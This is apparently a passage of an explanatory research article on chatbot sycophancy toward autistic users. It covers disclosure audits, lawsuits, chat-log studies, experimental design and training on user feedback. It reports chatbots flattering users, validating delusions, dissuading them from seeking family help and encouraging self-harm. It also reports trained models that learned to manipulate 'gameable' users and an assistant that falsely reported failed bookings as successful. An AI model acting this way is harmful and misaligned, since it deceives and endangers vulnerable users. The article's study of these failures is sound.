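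Disclosures in the group that included autism, ADHD and dyslexia reduced technical content about as much as disclosures of blindness or limited movement. They also led to a slightly more patronising tone, a difference of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, as measured by features such as analogies and phrases like "simply put". But the same group included "I have an intellectual disability", and some of its longer prompts asked for help with plain or structured language, so the researchers treat the result as exploratory. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 only on prompts that had already produced large changes in the other models, so those tests can show that newer commercial models sometimes simplify in this way, but not how often.

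### When caution is also agreement

Cautious advice differs from flattery. Telling someone to skip a party may imply that they couldn't cope with it, and a physics answer with the equations removed is more insulting than flattering. But cautious advice can also be sycophantic, if a chatbot tells people to stay at home because they seem to want to hear that.

Wohn and colleagues think sycophancy explains some of their results, because the models tended to give autistic users advice that autistic people are stereotypically expected to welcome. Two of the interviewees had a similar impression. But the audit can't confirm this, because in the dilemmas about invitations and dates, the user already seemed to be leaning towards the cautious option. The person invited for drinks is already drained, and the person with a date is anxious about going.

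In other dilemmas, caution and agreement would lead to different advice, and neither explains all the results. Someone who thinks their unusual idea is "cool" would like to be told to push for it, but going along with the group would be safer. Disclosure made three of the six models more likely to back the idea, which looks more like agreement than caution. Someone shoved by a stranger may want to be told to demand an apology, but disclosure made most models less likely to recommend that, which looks more like caution.

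A clearer test would use a person who wants to take the risk. Suppose a woman writes that she has been looking forward to a party all week and asks whether to go. If mentioning autism makes a chatbot more likely to tell her to stay at home, it is putting caution ahead of her wishes. A test for sycophancy would have her want something unwise, such as going to the party with a fever. If mentioning autism made the chatbot more likely to approve, disclosure would have increased sycophancy. No known study has run such a test for autism, ADHD or any other form of neurodivergence.

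The nearest evidence comes from research on users in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the content of the profile mattered, not just its presence. The increase from the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, which Park and colleagues used and which was one of the six models in the audit of autism disclosure. Results from GPT-4o mini may therefore exaggerate how much newer models respond to personal information.

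Each profile was a paragraph about an invented person, and the researchers wrote the test messages to suit it. A single statement such as "I am autistic" gives a model much less information. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that two models reflected users' perspectives more when earlier conversations accurately showed their political views, but that users' demographics made no significant difference. If diagnoses work like demographics, disclosure alone may not increase agreement much, whereas months of stored conversations might. But findings about politics don't reliably predict how a chatbot will respond to someone describing a quarrel with a friend.

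An autistic user might also receive more agreement without disclosing their autism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied whether the user seemed open to disagreement. When given no user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it. Some autistic people write bluntly and leave out softening phrases such as "I might be wrong, but". If a model responds to bluntness as if the user were closed to disagreement, which nobody has tested, it will correct these users less often, even when they would have welcomed the correction.

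## What do reported cases of harm show?

Two lawsuits contain unusually detailed accounts of autistic users who came to harm after long exchanges with chatbots that agreed with them. One concerns a man who used ChatGPT, and the other a teenager who used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only the plaintiff's side, and no court is known to have ruled on either account. The chatbot messages quoted in the complaints are better evidence than the claims around them, although the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote.

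### Jacob Irwin and ChatGPT

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, was 30 when he sued OpenAI in November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he is autistic, had no history of psychiatric incidents and had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for work. His five-year relationship ended in December 2024, but he still sent only 10 to 20 messages a day through March 2025.

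In April 2025 he began discussing quantum physics with ChatGPT, which almost always agreed with his theories. By 18 May he had told his mother that he had found a way to travel faster than light. He called ChatGPT his "AI brother". On 21 and 22 May he sent it 1,460 messages, an average of one every two minutes over the 48 hours.

The quoted replies go far beyond politeness. ChatGPT said his paper held up "shockingly well" and added, "That's not hype. That's the truth." When he questioned how new his theory was, it replied, "You're what historical figures will study." When he said he could hardly believe he had made such a discovery, it said, "You built something real." After a talk with his mother "grounded" him, ChatGPT said she had looked at him as if he were still 12.

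ChatGPT had also stored a note about him that listed his breakup, his "deep depression" and his "multiple major breakthroughs", so it could treat the discovery as an established fact in later replies. OpenAI had already withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update by late May, so that update alone can't explain what ChatGPT told him.

His mother took him to an emergency department on 26 May. In June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". According to the complaint, he spent 63 days in hospital between May and August and lost his home.

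The psychiatrist's opinion carries more weight than the lawyers', but nobody can observe what would have happened to Irwin without ChatGPT. He had been through a painful breakup and had gone days without sleep, which can be both a cause and a symptom of mania. The complaint also says that he stayed away from ChatGPT for about two months, yet his delusions returned in late June, during that break. When he went back to the chatbot in July, it greeted him as "you glorious maniac". The relapse during the break doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause, because an illness can outlast its trigger, but it does suggest that his delusions no longer depended on fresh praise.

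Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they sound. The complaint states that ChatGPT validated his delusions at least 1,298 times, but does not define validation where it gives the figure. It also reports that his mother asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong, and that ChatGPT "admitted" to several failures. A chatbot that tends to agree with users might well produce such admissions when questioned by a mother who already blames it.

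Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI called the situations in these lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. Irwin's suit joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026, according to his lawyers' case page, Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

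### A Texas teenager and Character.AI

The other case concerns an autistic boy whom the court papers call J.F. His mother, A.F., described the case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) and attached the complaint she had filed in December 2024. J.F. downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023, when he was 15, without his parents' knowledge. At the time, Apple's app store rated the app suitable for ages 12 and up.

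Over the next few months he stopped wanting to leave the house, lost 20 pounds, had panic attacks and harmed himself. He attacked his mother when she took his phone. His parents found the conversations that November. When his mother testified in September 2025, he was living in a residential treatment centre.

Some of the quoted replies took his side and went further than he had. He wrote that his parents tended to be overprotective "to a degree", and a character answered that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up". When he said he planned to show them his injuries so they could help, a character told him they didn't "sound like the type of people to care". He replied, "You're right." After he complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents, as Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) also reports.

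The complaint calls such replies sycophantic, but sycophancy explains only part of what it describes. One character brought up self-harm when he had not asked about it. Another called him a "spoiled kid" for not standing up to his parents, and a third made a sexual advance that he objected to. However, one character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline. The characters were playing roles, some of them hostile, so a less flattering version of the app could still have harmed him.

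J.F.'s parents could capture only a fraction of the conversations, and the company has the rest. The complaint says he was especially vulnerable because he was a minor, and doesn't attribute this to his autism. The account of events in Irwin's complaint also mentions Irwin's autism without saying that it made him easier to persuade.

A.F. testified that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, under a contract that limited the company's liability to $100. The company said the boy had accepted the contract at 15. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, according to Fortune (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in January that the company and Google, which A.F. had also sued, had agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including in Texas. The settlement probably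 covers A.F.'s lawsuit. The companies did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from one week in October 2026. Tech Justice Law, which brought another 2026 suit on behalf of a man with bipolar disorder, says it is the first against OpenAI to detail specific risks to disabled people. Lawyers do not have to mention that a client is autistic, so counting complaints that mention autism would not show how many autistic people have been harmed.

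### Chat logs from 19 users

Researchers can learn more from complete chat logs than from the excerpts in a complaint. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their use of chatbots. Some participants answered a public call, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by AI. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. About half involved pseudoscientific discoveries like Irwin's, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient.

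The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 features. On average across participants, the chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of its messages, and users expressed one in 15.5 per cent of theirs. The difference doesn't show that the chatbot usually introduced the delusion, because chatbots often write longer messages than users, which leaves more room for a delusional claim.

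The chatbot also praised, encouraged or reassured the user in 65 per cent of its messages. This category includes deserved praise and ordinary comfort, so not all of it was flattery. The paper puts sycophancy as a whole at "more than 70%" of chatbot messages in one place and "more than 80%" in another. Both figures include messages that only summarised what the user had said.

Some labels are more reliable than others. When people checked small samples of the labels, they agreed with 9 of 12 for endorsing a delusion and 15 of 18 for praise and encouragement. They agreed with only 4 of 13 for giving the user or their ideas "grand significance", so the published rate of 37.5 per cent for that behaviour is probably much too high.

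The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages. The chatbots soon discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10 per cent.

The study can't show whether neurodivergent people were overrepresented. It uses one label for any mental health condition users said they had, so "I think I have ADHD" counts the same as "I have bipolar". The language model applied this label to at least five messages from 15 of the 19 people, but the paper doesn't report autism or ADHD separately, and the researchers had no official diagnoses. They also didn't compare these logs with those of heavy chatbot users who hadn't become delusional.

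### Why cases can't show greater susceptibility

A complete count of autistic people among the reported cases would still not settle the question. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) says that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. If 1 in 127 people are autistic, as the World Health Organization estimates, and they face the same risk as everyone else, two or three of those cases should involve an autistic person. A case like Irwin's is therefore not evidence of a higher risk.

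A larger share could still mislead. Suppose that 8 of 100 reported cases involve autistic people, who make up 2 per cent of all users. These numbers are invented. The odds ratio compares the odds of being autistic among the cases with the odds among users:

(8 / 92) ÷ (2 / 98) ≈ 4.3

This looks like strong evidence that autistic users are more susceptible. But now suppose that only heavy users become delusional in this way, and that autistic people make up 4 per cent of heavy users. The right comparison is then with heavy users:

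(8 / 92) ÷ (4 / 96) ≈ 2.1

Half of the apparent effect came from autistic people spending more time with chatbots, which is a difference in exposure rather than in susceptibility.

Finally, suppose that a case is twice as likely to become public if the person is autistic, perhaps because relatives follow their life more closely or journalists find the story more striking. Correcting for this would halve the odds ratio to about 1, which means no difference.

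The ratio of 2.1 could also be too low. Many autistic adults have no diagnosis, so some people counted as non-autistic in these cases may be autistic. An isolated person may have nobody to notice the crisis or call a lawyer. If autistic people's cases were half as likely as other people's to become public, the ratio would rise to about 4.2. Nobody knows the size of any of these errors, so 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a large difference between autistic and non-autistic people or with none.

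### How the conversations escalated

The cases show that serious harm can follow long exchanges with a chatbot that agrees with the user, including when the user is autistic. They also record outcomes that researchers could not ethically try to produce in an experiment. Autistic people on forums had already warned one another that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions, and the messages quoted in Irwin's complaint show how this can happen.

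Irwin's conversations with the chatbot began with useful help, which gave him good reason to trust it. He then brought it ideas that he could not easily check, and it praised them. LegalReader's *Wisconsin Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT-Related “Delusions”* (2025), citing ABC News, reports that Irwin said the conversations "turned into flattery", then into grandiose thinking about his ideas, and finally into "me and the AI versus the world".

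He did express doubts, but he took them to the same chatbot that had praised his ideas. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90 per cent of sound theories and 51 per cent of unsound ones, and a man thinks his own theory has a 1 per cent chance of being right. If he asks ten times, gets ten endorsements and counts each as a separate opinion, he will raise his estimate to about 75 per cent. But if the chatbot would have endorsed this theory every time, the last nine answers gave him no new information.

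*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to show that sycophancy can lead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly to become confident in a false belief. Difficulty with theory of mind might make this more likely, but the effect occurs in the model without it.

In both lawsuits, the chatbot also undermined the people who might have intervened. Irwin's mother had briefly brought him back to reality before ChatGPT told him that she saw him as a child. J.F. had decided to ask his parents for help before a character talked him out of it. Such messages seem to be much rarer than praise. In the 19 users' logs, about 8 per cent of the chatbot's messages claimed that it understood or supported the user as nobody else did, and about 3 per cent dismissed contrary evidence. These messages may matter more than you would expect from their number,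 because a person who stops listening to everyone else can consult only the chatbot.

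## How can a difference in susceptibility be measured?

An experiment that randomly chose which participants talked to a flattering chatbot could show whether autistic people are more susceptible to flattery, which reported cases of harm can't. Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams have already run such experiments on the general public, so most of the method exists. The main obstacle is the large number of autistic participants needed.

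### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose researchers recruit autistic and non-autistic adults, then randomly give half of each group a sycophantic chatbot and the other half a neutral one. Everyone discusses a real conflict and rates how much they were in the right. The researchers want to know

(sycophantic − neutral among autistic people) − (sycophantic − neutral among non-autistic people),

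where "sycophantic" and "neutral" stand for the average ratings of the people who used each chatbot. Statisticians call this an interaction. If the sycophantic chatbot raises ratings by 0.8 standard deviations among autistic people and 0.6 among others, the interaction is 0.2. It wouldn't be enough to compare only the people who used the sycophantic chatbot, since autistic people might rate themselves higher or lower whichever chatbot they had used.

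Chance makes any average slightly wrong. With n people in each of the four cells, the typical error of each average is 1/√n standard deviations. The interaction combines four averages, so its typical error is 2/√n. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains that a true difference must be 2.8 times the typical error for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. For a difference of d standard deviations, d = 2.8 × 2/√n, which gives

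n ≈ 31.4 / d².

To detect a difference of 0.2, researchers would need about 785 people per cell, or 3,140 in all. That is more than took part in Cheng's three experiments or Ibrahim's five studies, and four times the total needed to detect an overall effect of 0.2. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues calculated in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004) that a trial with just enough people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect has only a 29 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of the same size.

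The interaction may well be smaller than the overall effect. Gelman thinks it is reasonable to start by assuming that it is half the size, in which case detecting it requires 16 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. For example, the loss of satisfaction with other people in Ibrahim's three-week study was 0.20 standard deviations. If the loss were 0.25 among autistic people and 0.15 among others, researchers would need about 12,600 participants to detect the difference.

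A large general sample would include too few autistic people. If 2 per cent of 800 participants are autistic, that is only 16 people, eight with each chatbot. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the effect of endorsement in Cheng's live chat. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations, the study would have about a 7 per cent chance of a significant result. Any significant result would also be badly wrong, because an estimate has to reach about 1.0 to be significant with so few autistic participants.

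Adding more non-autistic people barely helps, because even with an unlimited number of them, researchers would need about 785 autistic participants to detect a difference of 0.2. Michael and Brewer's experiment on criminal schemes, one of the larger comparisons of autistic and non-autistic adults, had 102.

Testing each group separately instead can suggest a difference where none exists. Suppose flattery has the same effect, 0.6 standard deviations, on everyone in the sample of 800. The effect would be clear among the 784 non-autistic people but would usually miss significance among the 16 autistic ones, and a reader could wrongly conclude that autistic people are immune. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues, separate tests misleadingly showed a significant effect in only one subgroup between 7 and 64 per cent of the time, depending on the trial.

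### Choosing and comparing the groups

Because autistic participants are scarce, researchers could give the AQ to a general sample and test whether flattery has more effect on people with higher scores. But the result would be about traits, and high scorers recruited online behaved differently from diagnosed people in Banker's bargaining game. A better study would recruit people with a diagnosis, give everyone the AQ as well, and separately analyse people who identify themselves as autistic.

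ADHD complicates the design because many people have both ADHD and autism. To separate their effects, researchers would need people with autism only, ADHD only, both and neither. Testing two chatbots would divide these four groups into eight cells, which would require 6,280 people at 785 per cell.

Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, but they can't randomly assign who is autistic, so the autistic and non-autistic groups will also differ in other ways, such as loneliness. Suppose flattery has an effect of 0.9 standard deviations on lonely people and 0.5 on everyone else, whether or not they are autistic. If 60 per cent of the autistic group and 30 per cent of the other group are lonely, the average effects will be 0.74 and 0.62. Flattery affects the autistic group more on average because more of its members are lonely, even though an autistic person is no more susceptible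 than an equally lonely non-autistic person.

Matching the groups on loneliness would make the difference of 0.12 disappear, so researchers should report the difference before and after accounting for loneliness, anxiety and chatbot use. They should measure all three before the conversation, because the chatbot could change how lonely or anxious people say they are.

A live chatbot may also flatter the two groups differently, even with the same instructions, for example if it agrees more with people who write bluntly. Prewritten replies solve this problem but make the conversation less realistic. Researchers could use prewritten replies in one experiment and a live chatbot in another, and count how often the live chatbot praised or agreed with each person.

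The kind of sycophancy matters too. Du and colleagues distinguish between agreement with a user's factual claims, judgements and feelings. An autistic participant might immediately reject a false claim but accept a chatbot's assurance that she was right to stop speaking to her sister. An experiment that combined all three kinds would miss this pattern.

Questionnaires can also create false differences. If autistic participants give every answer one point lower on a seven-point scale, the interaction stays the same, because subtracting the neutral average from the sycophantic one removes that point. But if they use the ends of the scale more, so that the same change in opinion moves their answer by 1.5 points instead of 1, they will look 50 per cent more susceptible. Researchers could use a pilot study to check ratings of trust or of being in the right for this kind of problem, as Clutterbuck's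 team did with the anthropomorphism questionnaire.

### Measuring recognition, belief, behaviour and reliance

A test of whether people recognise flattery has to include deserved praise. Otherwise, someone who dismisses every compliment would get a perfect score. Researchers could show participants several pieces of work with a chatbot's comments on each, and ask which comments praised the work more than it deserved. They should do this at the end of the study, because asking about flattery would make participants wary of it in any later task.

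*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to measure effects on beliefs and behaviour. The Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side, while others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by investing part of their bonus payment.

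Changes in belief did not always come with changes in behaviour. On investments, people who had talked to the model changed their minds more often than those who had read cards, and were more likely to stake money. On supplements, the groups differed in how often they changed their beliefs but not significantly in what they did. A study of flattery that measured only opinions could therefore overstate flattery's effect on behaviour.

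Counting manipulative phrases was a poor way to measure their effect. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear, when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8 per cent when they did not. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Similarly, a chatbot that compliments people twice as often may not change their minds twice as much.

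The study also shows how easily researchers can miss the interaction, even with 10,000 participants. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every outcome, but they compared overall rates in each country without subtracting the rates among people who had read cards. Participants in India might have been more likely to change their minds or spend their bonus whatever they had seen. The test shows that results from one country may not apply in another, but it doesn't show that AI persuasion works better in one of them.

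Reliance needs a different test, because relying on a chatbot is sensible when it is right. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that gave three right and three wrong answers. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. The researchers could see who accepted wrong answers, who rejected right ones and who checked the answers.

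Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended more on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, than on the answer. Some people always checked and others never did. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. But warmth made little difference in Cheng's experiments, where the chatbot judged a conflict instead of answering a factual question. An experiment on flattery should therefore vary warmth and agreement separately.

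The same method would work for comparing autistic and non-autistic users. If the autistic group accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, it would be more distrustful of chatbots in general rather than better at spotting their errors.

### Simulated neurodivergent users

Recruiting 1,570 autistic adults for the basic experiment would be slow and expensive, so researchers might want to simulate them with a language model. They could instruct the model to respond as an autistic woman who plans to open a café, have a sycophantic chatbot praise her plan, and repeat the conversation thousands of times overnight.

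*Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles* (Chiappone, Marocco and Milano, 2026) provides the best evidence for such simulations. In the study, 26 Italian adults answered 29 open-ended questions in writing and completed four questionnaires about autism and ADHD. The models GPT-4o and Qwen3 read each person's written answers and then completed the questionnaires as that person. The models' results were close to the participants' own on three questionnaires. They were less accurate on the fourth, the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), especially on its questions about attention to detail.

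The models also did better than random answers, but that is a weak test. Each simulation still required an interview with a real person, so the method saves less work than it seems to. A model that can reproduce how someone describes their own habits may not predict how that person reacts to praise.

Without an interview, the model has little information about the person it is simulating beyond the label "autistic". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a comparison of simulated and real survey answers, found that models greatly overestimate how well a person's identity predicts their attitudes. A simulated experiment could therefore exaggerate the difference between autistic and non-autistic people while hiding differences among autistic people. That would be a serious problem here, because autistic participants varied so much in several of the experiments on social pressure.

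*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models write in an autistic voice. The models were asked to rewrite 2,120 sentences from Reddit, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. Three could not do the task at all. Of the rest, one often left the autistic version blank although it could write the neurotypical one, and another invented content that matched stereotypes of each group.

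The researchers report that most models wrote nearly the same thing for both groups. That seems overstated, because the two versions had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 indicates identical meaning. The models were also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may do better.

Still, these failures show what could go wrong in a simulated experiment on flattery. Flattery will appear to affect both characters equally if the model writes them alike, while a model that relies on stereotypes will reproduce them in the results. The autistic characters that Park and colleagues created with GPT-4o mini were grateful for help and easily overwhelmed, so they might welcome a compliment that a real autistic person would find irritating. If the same model played both the flatterer and the user, its assumptions would shape both sides of the conversation.

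Simulated users are more useful for testing chatbots. Researchers could send a chatbot thousands of invented messages, some blunt and some hesitant, to see which get more praise. They would still need some real conversations for comparison, because Akbulut's team found that Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool that helps designers consider different ways of thinking, has a similarly modest purpose. Designers can use it to inspect the assumptions behind a simulated user, but its output is not presented as a neurodivergent person's testimony.

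### How an average can hide harm

Even a large experiment with real people can miss serious harm if researchers report only averages. Suppose flattery shifts the beliefs of 2 per cent of people by two standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. The average would shift by only 0.04 standard deviations, and researchers would need nearly 20,000 people to detect it.

Training can produce harm concentrated in this way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated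 the process several times.

In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most of the users preferred sensible advice, but some gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them to give in. The researchers called these users "gameable", and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

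Training favoured telling the groups apart because a model that did so could get good ratings from all users. A model that gave everyone sensible advice would please 98 per cent of them, and one that encouraged everyone would please 2 per cent.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxic language after training as before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in one. In that setting, a booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk people out of booking.

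These users were imaginary, and nothing in the study suggests that neurodivergent people are gameable. The study also shows a difference in how a model treats people, not in how people respond to the same treatment. A difference in response could lead to a difference in treatment, though nobody has tested this. If some autistic users gave more thumbs-ups to validating replies, and a model could recognise those users from their messages or stored memories, training on their ratings could increase the flattery they receive.

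Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later found, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, that the targeting depends heavily on the situation. They trained 11 small models with a different method and made half of the simulated users gameable. They scored how strongly each model encouraged harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics, then subtracted the average score for other users from the average for gameable ones.

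Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy setting but bigger gaps when an ordinary chatbot gave advice about risky behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of this contrast to two features. The therapist role seemed to make larger models more cautious, but these models were also better at detecting a user's desire for validation from their writing style, and at exploiting it. A model may therefore treat some people differently even without a description of the user or a disclosure.

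A standard sycophancy test predicted the gap well in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting, and most other safety tests predicted little. As in the earlier study, language models simulated the users, and they may reward different responses than real people would.

Companies have tried training on real users' reactions, with milder results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn more "Love" reactions. In the version trained most aggressively for this, the share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, because messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often earned that reaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that the developers decided not to train directly on predicted reactions. These reports show that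 real feedback can reward empty warmth, but they don't show that the models targeted particular users.

### Detecting overreliance in real conversations

Experiments usually last minutes or weeks, but some people talk to a chatbot for years. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for problems in long chat histories. It lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's reaction to a quarrel was justified. A separate list has 35 kinds of harm, such as losing confidence in one's own judgement. Because the lists are separate, researchers can ask whether relying on a chatbot leads to harm instead of assuming that it does.

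The researchers applied the lists to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They left out histories that were purely role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5 per cent.

The behaviours were also very unevenly spread, with five histories containing 60.7 per cent of all the user messages that showed one. An average across all users would poorly describe both those five people and everyone else.

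Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours fairly well. The two they missed were the rarest, with only six examples between them. However, the researchers tested the detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and most of the behaviours are much rarer in real conversations. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of the examples in such a set, and 80 per cent of the messages it flags do show the behaviour. If only 1 per cent of real messages show the behaviour, about six in seven of the messages it flags will be false positives.

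Before using these detectors to compare autistic and non-autistic people, researchers would have to check that the detectors work equally well for both groups. The most common behaviour on the list was sharing details of one's private life. An autistic worker might set off a detector by describing a quarrel at length so that a chatbot can explain what a colleague meant, even though the explanation helps them deal with the colleague. Autistic people should therefore help to label the messages used to test the detectors.

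### What a subgroup report should contain

A report on whether flattery affects autistic people differently should give more than one average per group. The table shows invented results for an experiment with 785 people in each cell. The figures after ± are 95 per cent margins of error.

| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | Autistic | Non-autistic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in feeling in the right (standard deviations) | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.14 |
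| Rise in the share who gave the highest possible rating (percentage points) | 13 ± 2.8 | 7 ± 2.4 | 6 ± 3.7 |

The averages in the first row are similar. If the researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.2 was too small to matter, they could conclude that the average effects were practically equal. But flattery also made an extra 13 in 100 autistic people completely certain they were right, compared with an extra 7 in 100 others, which the averages don't show.

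The second row compares shares because nobody can observe what a participant would have thought after using the other chatbot. Some people would have given the highest rating anyway, so the researchers have to subtract the share who gave it after using the neutral chatbot.

A study's results table should have separate rows for beliefs, behaviour, reliance, recognition and the amount of flattery each group received. Researchers should also report how they recruited each group, who had a diagnosis, and how many people in each group dropped out of each chatbot condition. If many autistic people abandoned the flattering chatbot because it annoyed them, those who stayed would make autistic people as a group look more susceptible than they are.

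Researchers should choose the groups and outcomes before they see the data, because comparing 20 groups will probably produce a striking difference by chance. *CONSORT*, a widely used guideline for reporting medical trials, has called since 2010 for planned subgroup analyses with a formal test of interaction. According to *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*, only 27 per cent of the medical and surgical trials in one review, from 2005 and 2006, reported such a test.

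Reporting which group flattery affected most is also useful, since a chatbot can be fairly harmless on average and still harm one group badly. But the largest measured effect often comes from a small group by chance. Suppose researchers divide 200 people into ten groups of 20, and the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations in every group. The largest measured effect will typically be about 1.0. Researchers should therefore test that group again with a new, larger sample before concluding that it is especially susceptible.

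Most chatbot studies will include too few autistic people to measure a difference in susceptibility. Researchers can still ask participants about diagnoses and publish the anonymous results, so that others can combine data from many studies. If a study has 16 autistic participants, researchers should report that this was too few to tell whether flattery affected them differently, not that the study found no difference.

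## How should chatbots be designed if flattery affects users differently?

Nobody yet knows whether neurodivergent users are more susceptible to flattery, but developers still have to decide how much their chatbots should agree with people. They could reduce sycophancy for everyone, adapt the chatbot for users known or presumed to be neurodivergent, or let each user choose how direct, warm and challenging it should be.

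One request can test all three policies. Suppose an autistic woman has emailed a colleague, copying in their manager: "Your report is late again. I can't start my part until I have it." The colleague said she had humiliated him and has not spoken to her since. She describes this to a chatbot, mentions that she is autistic and asks whether she was wrong.

### Less sycophancy for everyone

Under this policy, the chatbot gives her the answer it would give anyone:

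"Asking for the report was reasonable, since you couldn't start without it. Copying in your manager was probably a mistake if you hadn't asked him privately first, because it can look like a complaint about him. I've only heard your side. Had you asked him before?"

Under this policy, users wouldn't have to disclose that they are autistic, or even know it. The policy would help people even if autism made no difference to their susceptibility to flattery, so developers needn't wait for an experiment with thousands of participants before adopting it.

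The main objection is that people may dislike such a chatbot and stop using it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two versions told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent.

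Nearly 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. It made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. However, people who debated with it were more likely to become less confident than those who debated with the ordinary model.

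The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, so a company may win little approval by adding flattery but lose some by removing it. The ratings don't show whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or because it was less warm, since its instructions discouraged both needless agreement and needless validation.

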